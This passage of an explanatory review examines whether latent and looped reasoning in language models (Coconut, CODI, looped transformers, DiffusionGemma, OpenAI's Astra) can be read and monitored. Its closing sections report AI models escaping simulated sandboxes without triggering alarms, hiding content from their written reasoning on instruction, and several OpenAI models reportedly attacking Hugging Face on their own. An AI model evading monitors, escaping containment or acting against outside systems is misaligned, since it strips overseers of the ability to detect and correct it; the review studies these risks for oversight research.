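| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disrupted schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On logic puzzles, Coconut's hidden steps showed the most suggestive pattern, but the model did almost as well without them. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI clearly depended on their hidden steps. The version with the disrupted schedule did better without them, perhaps because its training had mixed in stages with fewer hidden steps.

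The hidden steps in the disrupted version of Coconut still influenced its answers when they were present. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one problem, then copied vectors from that run into a run on a different problem. On arithmetic, copying all the hidden steps moved the outputs of Coconut, its disrupted version and CODI strongly towards the answer to the first problem. A hidden step can therefore affect an answer without improving it, and removing the step tests only whether the model needs it.

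In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) draw a more optimistic conclusion from similar interventions on models with up to 8 billion weights. They describe the hidden vectors as faithful, compressed versions of written steps, and the early ones as critical. But most answers didn't depend on these vectors. Removing all of them changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%.

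Chang and colleagues changed up to 24.1% of answers by making small edits to an early vector. They chose these edits to make the correct answer more likely, so the result shows that the vector can steer the model but not that it normally contains a readable step. Moving a whole hidden sequence from one problem to another changed 2.5% of answers, while moving a written chain of thought changed 95%, so the words had far more control over the answer than the hidden vectors did in these models.

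### Are repeated blocks easier to study?

Looping could make some kinds of analysis easier because a model that reuses its layers has fewer distinct parts. If a block of four layers runs eight times, researchers have four sets of weights to understand instead of 32.

Blayney and colleagues found that what researchers know about feedforward models often applies to looped models too. Feedforward transformers tend to work in stages, in which some layers gather information from across the text and later ones refine the prediction of the next token. The researchers measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In each loop, the layers of Ouro, a looped model, followed a pattern like that of the feedforward Llama models. A Llama model converted to use loops repeated the middle stages of the original. Once the activity settled, each layer's attention stayed nearly the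 same from one loop to the next.

Huginn was the exception, since its stages didn't match those of any known feedforward model. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation after every layer, which prevents the very large activations that usually accompany these stages. In Huginn, Lu and colleagues found little sign of a step-by-step chain, so methods developed on ordinary transformers may not work well on it. Measuring how widely a layer spreads its attention doesn't show what result the model has reached.

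Sesodia and colleagues chose a task in which every intermediate result has a known value. The prompt lists, in scrambled order, the links of a ring of 16 numbered points, then asks where a given number of hops from a starting point leads. Four hops from 3 might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. The researchers trained small classifiers to identify each point on the path from the activity after every layer, and compared a four-layer block looped eight times with a 32-layer feedforward model.

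In the looped model, the points became decodable in order, a few layers apart, and the answer was available by the end of the fourth loop. The feedforward model learned the task only at a lower learning rate. In its first 25 layers, only the starting point was decodable, and all three intermediate points and the answer became decodable between layers 26 and 30. An observer would therefore see progress much earlier in the looped model.

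The researchers also copied the looped model's activity from one prompt into another with the same ring but a different starting point. The resulting answers showed that the model used the intermediate points. This is the best evidence here that looping can make hidden reasoning easier to follow, and it avoids the main weakness of relying on decoding alone. But a feedforward model trained to predict the answer at several intermediate layers also developed a series of steps, though they were less evenly spaced. Training a model to produce useful intermediate results may therefore matter more than looping itself.

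The task is also much simpler than ordinary reasoning. The researchers knew which 16 answers were possible at each step and could train a classifier for each. They would have no such list for a model deciding how to respond to a confidential email.

### Passing the loop through words

DiffusionGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind, generates a whole block of text at once by starting with random tokens and revising them repeatedly. It can change any token in the block on each pass. The next pass receives the latest draft and a vector for each position, which is the average of the likely tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times that of "dog".

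*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends on whether people can read these vectors. If they cannot, the depth is up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. That figure assumes 48 passes, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16. If people can read the vectors, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

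To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers restricted what the vectors could carry by keeping the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at each position and making all the others equal. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only tokens with a probability of at least 3% worked equally well.

They then examined the surviving tokens on 800 requests from real users. Most of those with a probability above 3% matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning. The top eight included more tokens hard to interpret, because the model often gave one token nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

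This is stronger evidence than a decoded pattern, since the model kept working when the researchers removed nearly everything except the readable tokens. But the probabilities are continuous numbers, and small differences between them could still carry hidden information, as happened with the named units in concept bottleneck models.

Reading each draft is also easier than understanding why it changed, because a later word can influence an earlier one and the model can revise many words at once. Engels and colleagues found examples of reasoning that did not follow the order of the text. Even so, monitors that read DiffusionGemma's output answered questions about its behaviour about as well as monitors that read Gemma 4's output did for Gemma 4.

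Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high opaque serial depth, because the vectors are not text. They welcome attempts to decode the vectors but expect such methods to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues also warn against generalising from DiffusionGemma, because its design keeps the vectors close to the embeddings of real tokens, and further training could weaken that link.

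Researchers could try the same restriction on a looped transformer by replacing the vector it feeds back with a blend of its eight most likely tokens. If accuracy fell sharply, the loop would probably be using information that those tokens leave out. But a model trained without the restriction might also lose accuracy because the blend was unfamiliar, so a fair test would allow some retraining.

### What overseers would lose

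Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, when OpenAI reportedly used it in part of its GPT-6 Astra model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might use more loops until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. An operator can raise the number of loops without retraining, so a model that starts with few loops may later run with more.

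The machine-learning researcher Raschka explains that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token but does not stop a looped model from writing out its reasoning. Kahn's claim that the final answer is the only thing such a model puts into words is therefore too strong. A model with more loops may need to write fewer steps, but so may a larger feedforward model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models, if those were shallower than GPT-4. They also note that monitors learn substantially less from Astra's written reasoning than from its predecessors'. Looping could explain this, but so could other differences between Astra and those models.

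Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that written reasoning was one of the only ways for investigators to piece together how several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026. Decoded vectors would be a poor replacement because someone would have to save them, and they would give a few likely tokens for each step instead of connected sentences.

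Monitoring a model's actions alone has become less reliable. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes models trying to escape from simulated sandboxes, or restricted environments. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the tested version lacked its usual safeguards.

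### Hidden reasoning without a loop

A model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer, so keeping that reasoning would not guarantee an honest record. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the tests don't measure how often models leave things out unprompted.

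A model's written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model cannot solve the problem without it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models needed written reasoning to complete a task and struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read it. Looping weakens this protection if it lets a model solve longer problems without writing. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that developers can also train an ordinary model to do in one pass through its layers what previously took several written steps. Less of the model's reasoning then appears in words, even though its opaque serial depth stays the same.

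AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. One is the need to write out reasoning steps. According to 凤凰网, Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out steps, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Since Astra reportedly uses loops, this jump is weak evidence about feedforward models. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on such design changes. To measure the contribution of looping, researchers would have to train looped and feedforward models of equal depth on the same data, then compare the hardest problems each can solve without writing anything down.
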